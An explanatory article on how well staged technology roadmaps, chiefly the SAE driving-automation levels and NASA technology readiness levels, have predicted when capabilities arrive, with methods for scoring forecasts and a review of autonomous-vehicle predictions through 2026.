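# How well staged technology roadmaps have predicted when capabilities arrive

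## What is a staged roadmap, and what does it predict?

A staged roadmap describes the development of a technology as a series of numbered steps, each more capable or mature than the one before. Engineers, governments and companies use these roadmaps to agree on how far a technology has progressed, and often to predict when it will reach later steps. Two well-known examples are the six levels of driving automation, which run from an ordinary car to one that drives itself wherever a person could, and the nine technology readiness levels, which follow a technology from a scientific principle to a working system in the field. AI companies have since defined similar numbered levels of ability for their own systems.

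Many of these series are only classifications. A level scale sorts systems or technologies into numbered stages and contains no dates. A dated roadmap is a plan or forecast that assigns a year to each stage. People easily confuse the two because a dated roadmap usually borrows its stages from a level scale. For example, a truck maker that announces "Level 4 by 2027" takes the level from an engineering standard and the year from its own plans. If 2027 passes without such a truck, the plan was wrong, but the missed date is not evidence against the standard.

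### The levels of driving automation

The usual definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of the standard J3016, which SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued in January 2014. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) traces the idea of numbering degrees of automation to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea machines, and notes that Sheridan later denied ever meaning it as "a prescription for designing automation".

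The SAE levels divide the work of driving between a person and a system.

| Level | Name (2021) | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | In what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
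| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled driver could manage |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. It can be very narrow. One example in the standard is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on fixed roads and only by day.

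The line between Levels 3 and 4 causes the most trouble. At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but has to take the wheel in good time when the system signals. At Level 4, the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop if nobody responds, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars. A car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

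In September 2026, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the short labels with longer ones. The label for Level 3, for instance, now describes automated driving under defined conditions in which a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. According to the catalogue entry, these labels are still not the definitions.

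### The technology readiness levels

NASA developed the technology readiness level, or TRL, in the 1970s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) attributes this to a recurring disagreement between researchers and mission planners over what counted as proof that a technology was ready. A seven-point version appeared in print in 1989 and the current nine-point version in 1995. From 2001 the US Department of Defense required TRLs in all its new procurement programmes.

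| TRL | What people have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Engineers have formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the critical function (proof of concept) |
| 4 | A component or rough test assembly works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component or rough test assembly works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system or subsystem works in a relevant environment |
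| 7 | A prototype of the system works in the target environment, such as space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has proved itself in successful missions |

Engineers normally assign a TRL to a single component. Each part of a spacecraft can have a high TRL even if the parts do not work together. Olechowski and colleagues name integration problems as a key cause of delay and budget overruns.

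The TRL and SAE scales look alike but measure different things. A TRL shows how much evidence people have gathered about one technology. An SAE level describes a kind of product, and each product of that kind has its own path from idea to operation. A Level 2 feature that millions of drivers use is mature, while a Level 4 truck can still be a prototype. This matters for prediction because reaching the next TRL means passing the next test of the same technology, whereas the next SAE level may be a different machine, made by a different company for different customers.

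### How a scale turns into a prediction

A scale gains dates when someone ties its stages to a schedule, as the Department of Defense did with TRLs. According to Olechowski and colleagues, a technology in the department's acquisition process is expected to reach TRL 4 by the first of three formal reviews, TRL 6 by the second and TRL 7 by the third. Once a programme office sets calendar dates for those reviews, it has a dated roadmap.

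A date in a roadmap may be a target, which people commit to work towards, or a forecast of what they expect to happen. A manager can set a target of 2027 while expecting 2029, since a tight date keeps suppliers and staff moving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that PlusAI, a developer of self-driving software for trucks, was aiming for commercial deployment in factory-built Level 4 heavy trucks in 2027. That date is a target, but it would also be a forecast if the company or an outside analyst said that trucks would probably be in service by then. Both kinds of date can be compared with events, but a missed target doesn't necessarily show that anyone held a mistaken belief, as a missed forecast does, because the target may just have been ambitious.

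### What people read into the numbers

When a roadmap numbers its stages, people tend to assume that the stages will arrive in order, that the steps between them are of similar size, and that somebody will occupy every stage. The numbers alone do not establish any of these assumptions.

SAE has said from the start that its levels of driving automation need not arrive in order. *Automated Driving*, its short summary of the original J3016, says the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". The 2021 edition of J3016 calls them "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and adds that their numbering implies no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment.

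The standard also contains a good reason for the disclaimer. Airport shuttles and other people movers on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades. Their domain is so simple that the task is comparatively easy, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The committee acknowledges that, for simplicity, it used a single scale to cover two separate questions, how much of the driving the system does and in what conditions. A developer can therefore reach a high level early by narrowing the conditions far enough.

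SAE International goes further and describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers on an ordinal scale give an order but not the distance between steps, like finishing places in a race. On a nominal scale they are only names, like the numbers of bus routes. SAE seems to overstate its case, because its own table has an order. With each level, the system takes over more of the driver's work or, at the last step, does it in more places. SAE can fairly deny that the levels follow the same order in difficulty or date of arrival. It is safer to assume that TRLs do, since a test in the target environment normally follows tests in the laboratory.

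The idea that steps are comparable has less support on either scale. J3016 forbids fractional levels such as 2.5, on the grounds that a feature either handles its own failures or relies on a person to do so. That leaves no halfway point from which to measure the length of a step. For TRLs, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and their list of fifteen challenges included the effort needed to progress from one level to the next and the imprecision of the scale. The unknown distances between levels also limit the arithmetic that can properly be done with TRLs. Finer numbers do not solve the problem. Walford reported that PlusAI put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how long the other 6.6% will take.

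The assumption that every stage will occur is the easiest to miss. Even *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021), a careful guide to the terminology, calls Level 3 a "perhaps necessary, but not desirable, transitional step" towards higher levels and assumes that a vehicle at a high level can operate at all the lower ones. Neither claim follows from the definitions. J3016 allows for driverless vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, and nobody sitting in one could do the driver's share of the work at Level 1 or 2. A company may also have good reasons to skip a stage. Canellas and Haga argue that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up a monitoring task for long, which makes Level 2, where the driver must supervise at all times, a poor stage to stop at. A developer who accepts that argument might go straight to building a system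 that needs no supervisor.

### How to score a roadmap

Scoring starts from the roadmap as first published, with the stages in their original wording. One can then ask how far off the dates were, whether the stages came in the predicted order, whether any never appeared, and whether anyone later changed what a stage meant.

Error in date is the year of arrival minus the forecast year, so a positive number means the stage arrived late. An error of three years matters more in a short forecast than in a long one, so schedule slippage measures how much longer the work took than first estimated, as a percentage of the estimate. If a roadmap published in year P forecast a stage for year F, and the stage arrived in year A, the slippage is (A − F) / (F − P) × 100%.

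As an invented example, suppose a company published a roadmap for fruit-picking robots in 2015. Somebody scores it at the end of 2026, counting a stage as reached when the first customer can buy a robot with that stage's capability.

| Stage, in the wording of 2015 | Forecast | First sale | Error in date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot picks while a worker guides it | 2017 | 2018 | 1 year late | 50% |
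| 2. Robot picks alone while a worker stands by | 2019 | None so far | At least 7 years overdue | At least 175% |
| 3. Robot picks a whole harvest with nobody standing by | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years late | 37.5% |

The two robots that reached the market were two years late on average. Guided picking was late by fewer years than the unattended robot, but its slippage was larger because the company had allowed only two years for it and eight for the other. A scorer can make either forecast look better by reporting only the error in years or only the slippage.

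Standby picking is hard to score. Leaving it out makes the roadmap look more accurate than it was, but counting it as seven years late raises the average error to at least 3.7 years, even though the company may have stopped wanting to build it. It is better to record the stage as skipped and give the average with and without it. That label is provisional, because if a standby robot goes on sale in 2028, the stage will count as nine years late and out of order.

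One can score the predicted order by comparing the stages in pairs. The roadmap correctly put guided picking before both of the others but wrongly put standby picking before unattended picking, so it got two of the three pairs right. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average, so a short roadmap can provide very little evidence of how well its authors predict order.

Suppose that in 2022 the company had changed "a whole harvest" to "one greenhouse row" and announced that it had reached the final stage. By its account, the unattended robot would have arrived a year early. Averaging that with the one-year delay for guided picking gives an error of zero, so a roadmap that ran two years late would appear to have been on time. Scoring against the original wording and listing the revision separately avoids this problem.

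An honest change to a stage's definition disrupts a comparison of dates as much as a convenient one does. When NASA expanded its scale from seven levels to nine, "TRL 7" went from being the top level to meaning a prototype in its target environment, so a plan from 1990 and a plan from 2000 may use the same number for different achievements. Until 2021, J3016 allowed vehicles built only for driverless operation at Levels 4 and 5; that year's edition also allowed them at Level 3 if a person elsewhere is ready to drive remotely. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a history written for the standard's tenth anniversary, attributes such changes to what engineers learned, including about the human role in automated driving.

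Another difficulty with the SAE levels is that no test can settle whether a system has reached one. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the US Department of Transportation's guidance has manufacturers determine the level of their own systems, while the federal road safety agency reviews the choice and tells them if it disagrees. A manufacturer that predicted it would reach a level may therefore also be the one that announces it has done so.

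### Demonstration, sale and wide use

Under J3016, a prototype counts as Level 4 from its first test drive if its maker intends it to be Level 4, even if a safety driver intervenes when necessary. Someone who forecast "Level 4 by 2020" could therefore claim success based on one test vehicle, years before the public could ride in one.

Suppose the company in the invented roadmap first demonstrated its unattended robot in 2020, began selling it in 2026, and has yet to see most growers adopt it. Measured against the forecast of 2023, the robot was demonstrated three years early and sold three years late, and the forecast is still open if it meant adoption by most growers. A roadmap that reads only "unattended picking: 2023" permits all of these readings. A scorer has to choose among them before learning the outcome, because choosing afterwards can produce almost any verdict.

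The events also depend on different things. A demonstration requires the machine to work in conditions its makers chose. Selling it requires reliability, an acceptable price, legal permission and someone willing to take responsibility for accidents. Wide use depends on buyers, who may keep their old equipment until it wears out. SAE International's definitions allow for part of this gap. A manufacturer may restrict where a system operates because of revenue or risk rather than any technical limit, and a system able to drive on every US road would still be Level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada. The TRL scale separates a prototype (TRL 6 and 7) from a system in service (TRL 9), but it has no stage for adoption, so a one-of-a-kind instrument on Mars can reach TRL 9.

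PlusAI's target for 2027 is clearer than most in this respect, because it concerns commercial deployment. A small driverless fleet carrying paid freight would meet it, even if nearly every other heavy truck still had a human driver, but test trucks with safety drivers would not.

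## Did automated driving arrive in the order and at the dates forecast?

Level 4 reached the public before Level 3. In October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service in Phoenix, Arizona, to all riders. The first car with a Level 3 feature, a Honda saloon for the Japanese market, followed in March 2021. Since then driverless taxis have spread to more than a dozen American cities, while several carmakers have withdrawn from Level 3. No company offers a Level 5 vehicle. Most forecasters had expected all three levels sooner, and many had expected them to arrive in numerical order.

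### What forecasters expected

The fullest check of the forecasts is *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues. They searched four databases for American or worldwide forecasts about passenger vehicles and got 2,421 results. They read 633 articles in full and found forecasts in 100, most of them copied from elsewhere. After tracing the originals, they had 67 forecasts from 43 sources. Six concerned automated highways, an older idea in which equipment in the road would help guide closely spaced cars. Another 26 concerned market share, eight concerned the readiness of the technology, and 27 gave a year in which people would be able to buy or use the vehicles.

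| SAE level | Forecasts of commercial availability | Mean years ahead | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 5 | 4 to 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.3 | 5 | 0 to 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 4 | 0 to 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.9 | 13 | 8 to 28 |

The table counts years from each forecast's publication and uses the earliest year where a source gave a range. The latest years in those few ranges give longer means, of 8 years for Level 3 and 7 for Level 4.

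On these averages Level 4 comes sooner than Level 3, but forecasters didn't necessarily expect anyone to skip a level. Only three forecasts concern Level 3, and different people made them in different years. A six-year forecast made in 2012 gives an earlier date (2018) than a four-year forecast made in 2018 (2022).

Oddly, the forecasts also put Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on sale before the technology is ready. They put readiness 10 years away for Level 3 (a single forecast) and 6.5 years away for Level 4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that cautious writers gave dates only for the technology, so the sales forecasts came from optimists.

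The reviewers searched newspapers and press releases from 2010 to September 2022 for the companies' own forecasts and collected 36, without trying to be exhaustive. The median forecast was 4.5 years for private cars and 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries. It was 1.5 years for the technology itself, though four of those six forecasts came from Tesla.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that no forecast of mass deployment had come true by September 2022. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Many sources named no SAE level, so the reviewers inferred one from the context. The dates are also uncertain. The reviewers cite a 2015 public survey for full automation in half of all vehicles by 2050, but *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) cites what appears to be the same survey for a date around 2030.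 The company list also mixes targets with forecasts, and newspapers are more likely to print bold dates.

At least one forecast that the review marks as unrealised seems to have come true. In 2015 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, forecast self-driving vehicles in limited areas by 2020, not necessarily made by Ford. The review's own list of events includes self-driving rides on fixed routes in Texas in 2018 and Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020. Fields had not promised mass deployment or a car that people could buy, so his forecast was correct as the review words it.

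The results also depend on the year of scoring, because a forecast can fail only after its date has passed. The 23 company forecasts that the review marks as unrealised had an average horizon of 2.9 years, compared with 8.7 years for the other 13. Scoring in 2022 therefore tested the forecasts with the shortest horizons, while most of the longer-range ones could not yet be judged.

### Forecasts that have come due since 2022

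Eight of the open company forecasts came due between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Agrawal and colleagues call a vehicle "automated" if it is at Level 3 or above, "self-driving" if it is at Level 4 or 5 with a safety driver, and "driverless" if it has no safety driver.

| Company and year of forecast | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2012 | Driverless vehicles commercially available | 2022 | No private car on sale; driverless taxis in a few places |
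| Motional, 2020 | Automated taxis with Lyft in major US cities | 2023 | Las Vegas only, with safety drivers |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Automotive-grade production of its fleet | 2023 | Production began in 2025 |
| Aurora, 2019 | Self-driving taxis on the road | 2024 | Waymo ran them; Aurora had turned to trucks |
| Continental, 2016 | Automated vehicles available for motorways | 2025 | Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 feature for motorway jams from 2022 |
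| Nissan, 2016 | Driverless vehicle commercially available | 2025 | Missed |
| Honda, 2017 | "Production-ready" Level 4 vehicles | 2025 | No Level 4 Honda on sale |
| Renault-Nissan and Microsoft, 2017 | Driverless taxis available | 2025 | Other companies ran them |

The forecasts by Aurora, Continental and Renault-Nissan came true if a product from any company counts. By that standard, Intel's also came true if a taxi ride counts as commercial availability. If each company had to deliver the product itself, only Continental's came true, because Continental makes car parts and was forecasting the market.

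Aurora's forecast came from Chris Urmson, who had been badly wrong before. In 2014, when he led Google's self-driving project, he said that his son would never need a driving licence because the technology would be everywhere by 2019. His 2019 forecast was far more modest. Agrawal and colleagues report it as potentially thousands of vehicles by 2024, but the headline of the article they cite gives the figure as hundreds. Waymo alone had several hundred vehicles by the end of 2024.

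The forecasts for Level 3 missed by the least. Honda announced in 2017 that it would mass-produce a Level 3 car in 2020. It leased the first one in March 2021, one calendar year late on a three-year forecast, which is a schedule slippage of 33%. It made only 100, far short of mass production. Mercedes-Benz said in 2018 that some of its models would offer "eyes off" driving in 2020, and opened sales in Germany in May 2022, a slippage of 100%. In 2021, BMW promised Level 3 for 2022, and it delivered it in 2024, a slippage of 200%. None of the three was more than two years late, and BMW's percentage is the highest only because its forecast was just one year ahead.

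Companies' forecasts did worse at the higher levels. The Drive's *How Long, Really, Until Self-Driving Cars Hit the Streets?* lists Level 4 by 2020 for Audi and Ford, Levels 4 and 5 by 2021 for BMW, Level 4 by 2025 for Bosch and Level 5 by 2025 for Nvidia. Only Bosch's forecast arguably came true. In 2022 the German authorities approved a Level 4 system by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz that parks cars with nobody inside, but its operational design domain is a single garage at Stuttgart airport. A system restricted like this would not meet Nvidia's forecast, because Level 5 allows no such limits.

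ABI Research, a market-research firm, came closer by forecasting a mix of levels. It expected Levels 2 and 3 together to account for most of the automated vehicles sold in 2026. They do, but nearly all of those vehicles are Level 2, and a forecast that combines two levels can be right even when one of them fails.

### The European roadmaps

European organisations went further than most companies by putting a date on every level. The European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC) brings together industry, researchers and public authorities. Its *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) placed the SAE levels on a timeline from 2015 to 2030 and described step-by-step progress from the driver aids already on sale to full automation. Kyriakidis and colleagues concluded from it that Levels 3 and 4 could be in use by 2020. The roadmap gave "only a rough time estimation" for Level 5.

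The European Commission's *Connected and Automated Transport* (2019) also forecast cars and trucks that could handle specific motorway situations at Levels 3 and 4 by 2020, along with convoys of electronically linked trucks. It summarises a 2015 roadmap by EPoSS, a European association for smart-systems technology, whose milestones were conditional automation at low speeds and in motorway jams by 2020, high and full automation on motorways by 2025, and self-driving cars in cities by 2030.

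In 2020 Level 3 was still in trials in Europe. ERTRAC's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022) records that one European project tested Level 3 functions for motorways in 2019 and 2020, and that another worked on truck convoys until 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Level 3 in 2022, for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, which is a slippage of 40% for a forecast made in 2015. No private car with Level 4 for motorways was on sale by the end of 2025, so the slippage for Level 4 is at least 100%. In a call for research proposals, the Commission correctly expected Level 3 on the market "by 2020 to 2025", although a six-year window is much easier to hit than a single year.

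The roadmaps were also wrong about where high automation would start. A presentation by ERTRAC (2017) put a motorway autopilot before automated driving on urban roads, and the 2022 roadmap still called motorways the most likely place for the first products that drive without human responsibility. In the United States, Waymo had already carried the public on city streets for five years when it opened motorway rides to them in November 2025. If the opening of one service counts as deployment, self-driving cars reached cities ten years before EPoSS's date. The American services show that automated cars didn't have to work on motorways before they could work in cities, but not that EPoSS was wrong about Europe.

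The European planners sensibly put motorways first, because motorways have no pedestrians or crossings and the driving is simpler. They probably gave too little weight to speed. An automated taxi that can't handle a situation in a city can usually stop where it is, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. The planners were also thinking mainly of privately owned cars. A private buyer wants a feature that works on long journeys, whereas a taxi company can earn money within one city.

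The meaning of ERTRAC's dates also changed. Its 2015 charts showed "deployment" paths, but its *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) showed "development" paths and explained that a date means TRL 7 to 9, "ready from a technology perspective". Because a prototype is enough for TRL 7, a few test cars could fulfil a forecast that readers such as Kyriakidis and colleagues had understood as a date for use on the road.

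By 2022 ERTRAC had stopped arranging its roadmap by level of automation and instead used four settings: motorways, confined areas, urban traffic and rural roads. Even in its vision for 2050, automated vehicles have limits beyond which a person may have to drive. In Intertraffic's *Automated Driving: The Roadmap*, Joost Vantomme, a specialist in European transport policy, recalled that twenty years earlier people had expected driverless vehicles in 2010. The expected date later moved to 2020, and by the time he spoke it was 2030 or even 2035.

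### Where the levels stood in late 2026

Waymo has the largest driverless service in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities at the start of September, when the company began accepting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on almost the same day. A single city can also have more than one arrival date. San Diego got its first public riders in September, but the service became available to anyone who downloaded the app only in October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company enlarged five of its service areas within a week later that month.

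State data are the best measure of use. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. But the cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, which suggests that a Level 4 service can work without yet being efficient.

Waymo's fleet remains small compared with forecasts of automated vehicles' fleet share. Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Seven smaller fleets bring the total to at least 3,600. Most fleet-share forecasts reviewed by Agrawal and colleagues put automated vehicles at 10 to 25% of all vehicles by 2030. The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles, so 10% would be nearly 8,000 times Waymo's fleet. Those forecasts are not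 yet due, but it is hard to see how they could come true.

Other companies run similar services. Tesla opened one in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 began carrying some passengers there without one. Elon Musk had forecast in 2019 that Tesla owners would be running a driverless taxi service in 2020. The service started five years later than that, using Tesla's own cars rather than its customers'. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also carry paying passengers without a driver.

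Three carmakers have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz left its Level 3 feature out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026, and BMW dropped its version from the revised 7 Series. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, developed a Level 3 system but never put it on sale. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. The carmakers may return to Level 3, but for now they are selling better versions of Level 2.

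### Why Level 4 grew while Level 3 shrank

*The truth about self driving cars*, an essay written when companies were promising automated cars for 2020, already suggested that Level 3 might be as far off as Level 5. Level 3 is difficult because the system has to hand control back to a person who has stopped watching the road.

Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers on this subject in 2015. One of them, Neville Stanton, compared the problem with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. They were trained professionals whose job was to supervise the autopilot, whereas a driver at Level 3 has less training and may be reading when the car signals them to take over. Stanton thought automated cars were worthwhile only if drivers didn't have to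 supervise them and weren't liable for them.

Another of the researchers, Thierry Bellet, pointed out that drivers need time to understand the traffic around them before they can take control, so the car has to go more slowly and keep larger safety margins. A driver who needs ten seconds to take control will travel 361 metres at 130 km/h, and 167 metres at 60 km/h. This helps to explain why the first Level 3 features worked only in slow motorway traffic. That restriction made them less attractive, because they were expensive and useful only in traffic jams on suitable roads.

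A driver may also fail to respond at all. In ERTRAC's 2015 description of a Level 3 motorway feature, the system asks the driver to take over within a specific time. The 2019 edition adds that if the driver does not, the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Guaranteeing that stop requires much of the backup equipment of a Level 4 car, so the buyer of a Level 3 car pays for a good part of Level 4 but is still not allowed to sleep while the car drives.

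The economics are different for a taxi company, which saves the driver's wage and can earn money from the car for most of the day. The 2019 roadmap calls the absence of any human intervention a "prerequisite for economic efficiency" in automated shuttles. A taxi operator can also choose streets it has mapped in detail, suspend the service in bad weather and send staff to a stranded car. Narrow operating conditions make a private car unattractive, but they are tolerable in a taxi because the passenger only wants to reach an address inside the service area.

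Liability is also clearer for a robotaxi than for a Level 3 car. The robotaxi company owns and operates the car, so there is little doubt about who was driving. After a crash during a Level 3 handover, the manufacturer and the motorist can each argue that the other was in charge. In 2019 the European Commission still listed responsibility, liability and insurance among the open legal questions. A carmaker can avoid most of this uncertainty by selling a Level 2 feature that steers and brakes on the same motorway while the driver watches. That gives the customer much of the comfort of Level 3 at a lower price.

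It is hard to tell how much each of these causes contributed. There were too few Level 3 cars on the road to show whether handovers led to many accidents, and the reasons Reuters gave for Stellantis were commercial and technical. The handover problem probably held back Level 3 indirectly, because engineers needed speed limits and backup systems to make handovers safe.

### Did regulation or funding cause the delays?

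Many people in the car industry have blamed regulation, and Agrawal and colleagues tend to agree. They call the lack of a consistent legal framework in the United States the most critical barrier. Because only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, they wrongly infer that more than half of the states did not permit any. A state without a testing law has not necessarily banned tests. By their own account, Google was testing cars on Californian roads in 2010, before the state had any law on automated vehicles. This was legal because a safety driver sat ready to take over.

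Regulation delayed some products. The United Nations rules that most European countries use to approve vehicles had no provision for Level 3 until January 2021, so Mercedes-Benz could hardly have met its 2020 date in Germany. The rules then limited Level 3 to 60 km/h for two years. California did not let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides during testing, and it took months to approve their paid services.

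But rules that delay the whole industry cannot explain why Level 4 overtook Level 3. California permitted both Waymo's Level 4 taxis and the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz. Waymo reached 1.5 million rides a month there, while Mercedes-Benz dropped its system. Level 3 did not become widespread in Germany either when the speed cap rose. Some of the events that failed to happen on schedule needed no special permission, such as the drive across the United States that Tesla planned to demonstrate in 2017.

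Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the first missed dates. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions during the pandemic to cut costs. In October 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the developer it had backed, and wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. By then Cruise had already missed its 2019 target for a commercial launch "at scale", and Ford and Argo had missed their 2021 target for putting Level 4 taxis into production. Investors seem to have left because progress was slow and expensive. Their departure ended projects that might still have launched late, so lack of funding helps explain why there are so few operators now.

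### Did forecasts made after 2020 overcorrect?

After so many missed dates, a few forecasters became too cautious. In 2022 Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away, according to a review by Agrawal and colleagues. Zoox began carrying the public in driverless vehicles in Las Vegas in September 2025. The company may have meant a much larger deployment, but as worded in the review, its forecast was at least 17 years too pessimistic.

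In August 2020, Kulmala, Ulrich and colleagues published forecasts for Europe's road authorities in *Road map for developing road operator core business utilising connectivity and automation*, and they were partly right. They reported that many earlier forecasts had proved too optimistic. They expected the first Level 4 vehicles to be shuttles and robotaxis in tightly limited conditions, which was a better guess than a motorway autopilot. They also expected a safety operator on board, but within two months Waymo was carrying the public in Phoenix without one. Some of the experts they cited did not expect fully automated vehicles until after 2070. That forecast is for vehicles that can drive anywhere, so driverless taxis in 14 cities do not disprove it.

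The best forecast of that year came from Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote that widespread deployment without safety drivers would take at least a decade. They expected it to spread region by region, with longer delays in rural areas and places with cold winters. Six years later, the spread has closely followed that description. Waymo's largest fleets are in California and Arizona, and it did not reach Denver, where it snows, until 2026. The forecast will prove too cautious only if driverless service is widespread across the country before 2030.

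Many companies were no more cautious after the failures of the 2010s had become common knowledge. In 2021 Tesla forecast Level 5 technology by the end of that year, BMW promised Level 3 for 2022, and Ford planned to have a self-driving taxi business in Austin in 2022, but all three were wrong.

More recent forecasts describe separate markets instead of giving a single date for the self-driving car. S&P Global Mobility's *Fuel for thought waiting for autonomy* forecasts that automation up to 2035 will consist mainly of robotaxis within fixed areas and hands-off features that still need the driver's engagement. It does not forecast Level 5 in that period. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles*, which summarises the consultancy's work with the World Economic Forum, predicts that Level 2 and enhanced versions of it will dominate private cars. Both forecasts match the situation in 2026, but they were easier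 to make than those of 2015 because the robotaxis and hands-off features they describe were already on the road.

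## Do technology readiness levels predict how long a technology will take?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a fair guide to which programmes will overrun on average, but a poor guide to how long any one technology will take. In several sets of American data, programmes that started with less mature technology tended to run later. But programmes that start at the same TRL differ so much that a manager can't tell from the number alone whether a five-year plan will take five years or fifteen.

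The order of the TRLs is rarely in doubt, unlike the order of the levels of driving automation, so researchers have mainly studied how long technologies take to move from one TRL to the next.

### Overruns in 28 NASA programmes

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) calculated the schedule slippage of 28 NASA programmes from their planned and actual durations. They had each programme's average TRL at the start, weighted by component cost, and rounded it down (4.62 became 4) because they expected the least mature components to cause the delays.

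| TRL at the start | Mean slippage observed | Mean slippage on the fitted curve | Worst case on a second fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The curve for the mean is:

slippage = 8.29 × exp(−0.56 × TRL)

A result of 0.88 means slippage of 88%. Each additional level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%, because exp(−0.56) is about 0.57. The worst-case curve, 20.47 × exp(−0.57 × TRL), has almost the same shape but starts about two and a half times higher.

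Suppose a manager estimates that a programme will take five years. If it starts at TRL 4, the expected slippage is 8.29 × exp(−2.24) = 0.88 of the estimate, so the programme should take 5 × 1.88, or about 9.4 years. If it starts at TRL 7, the expected slippage is 0.16 and the programme should take about 5.8 years. In the worst case, it would take about 15.5 years from TRL 4 and 6.9 years from TRL 7.

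Dubos and colleagues chose this type of curve because they wanted slippage to fall with each level, and by less each time. The five averages drop steeply between TRL 5 and TRL 6 and hardly at all between TRL 6 and TRL 7, so a single step down at TRL 6 would describe them nearly as well as the curve.

At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. The researchers were surprised to find this at TRLs 4 and 5, and suspected that those programmes had built spare time into their first estimates. Slippage depends on the planners as well as on the technology. If NASA's planners had added 78% to every schedule that began at TRL 4, the average slippage at that level would have been zero, although the work would have taken just as long. The curve therefore measures how optimistic these planners were about immature technology, and another agency would need its own curve.

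Dubos and colleagues recommend that managers add a schedule margin based on how much risk they are willing to accept. For a programme that starts at TRL 6, they calculate that a 30% margin leaves an even chance of overrunning it, a 43% margin leaves a one-in-five chance and a 56% margin leaves a one-in-twenty chance. These figures assume that slippage follows a bell curve, because about six programmes per level were too few to show the real distribution. Among big projects, a few often finish extremely late, and if that is true of these programmes, the larger margins are too small.

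### Why the curve seems to fit so well

The NASA curve has an R² of 0.94, which means it accounts for 94% of the variation in the five averages in the table. The researchers fitted it to those averages rather than to the 28 individual programmes, and averaging hides most of the scatter between programmes.

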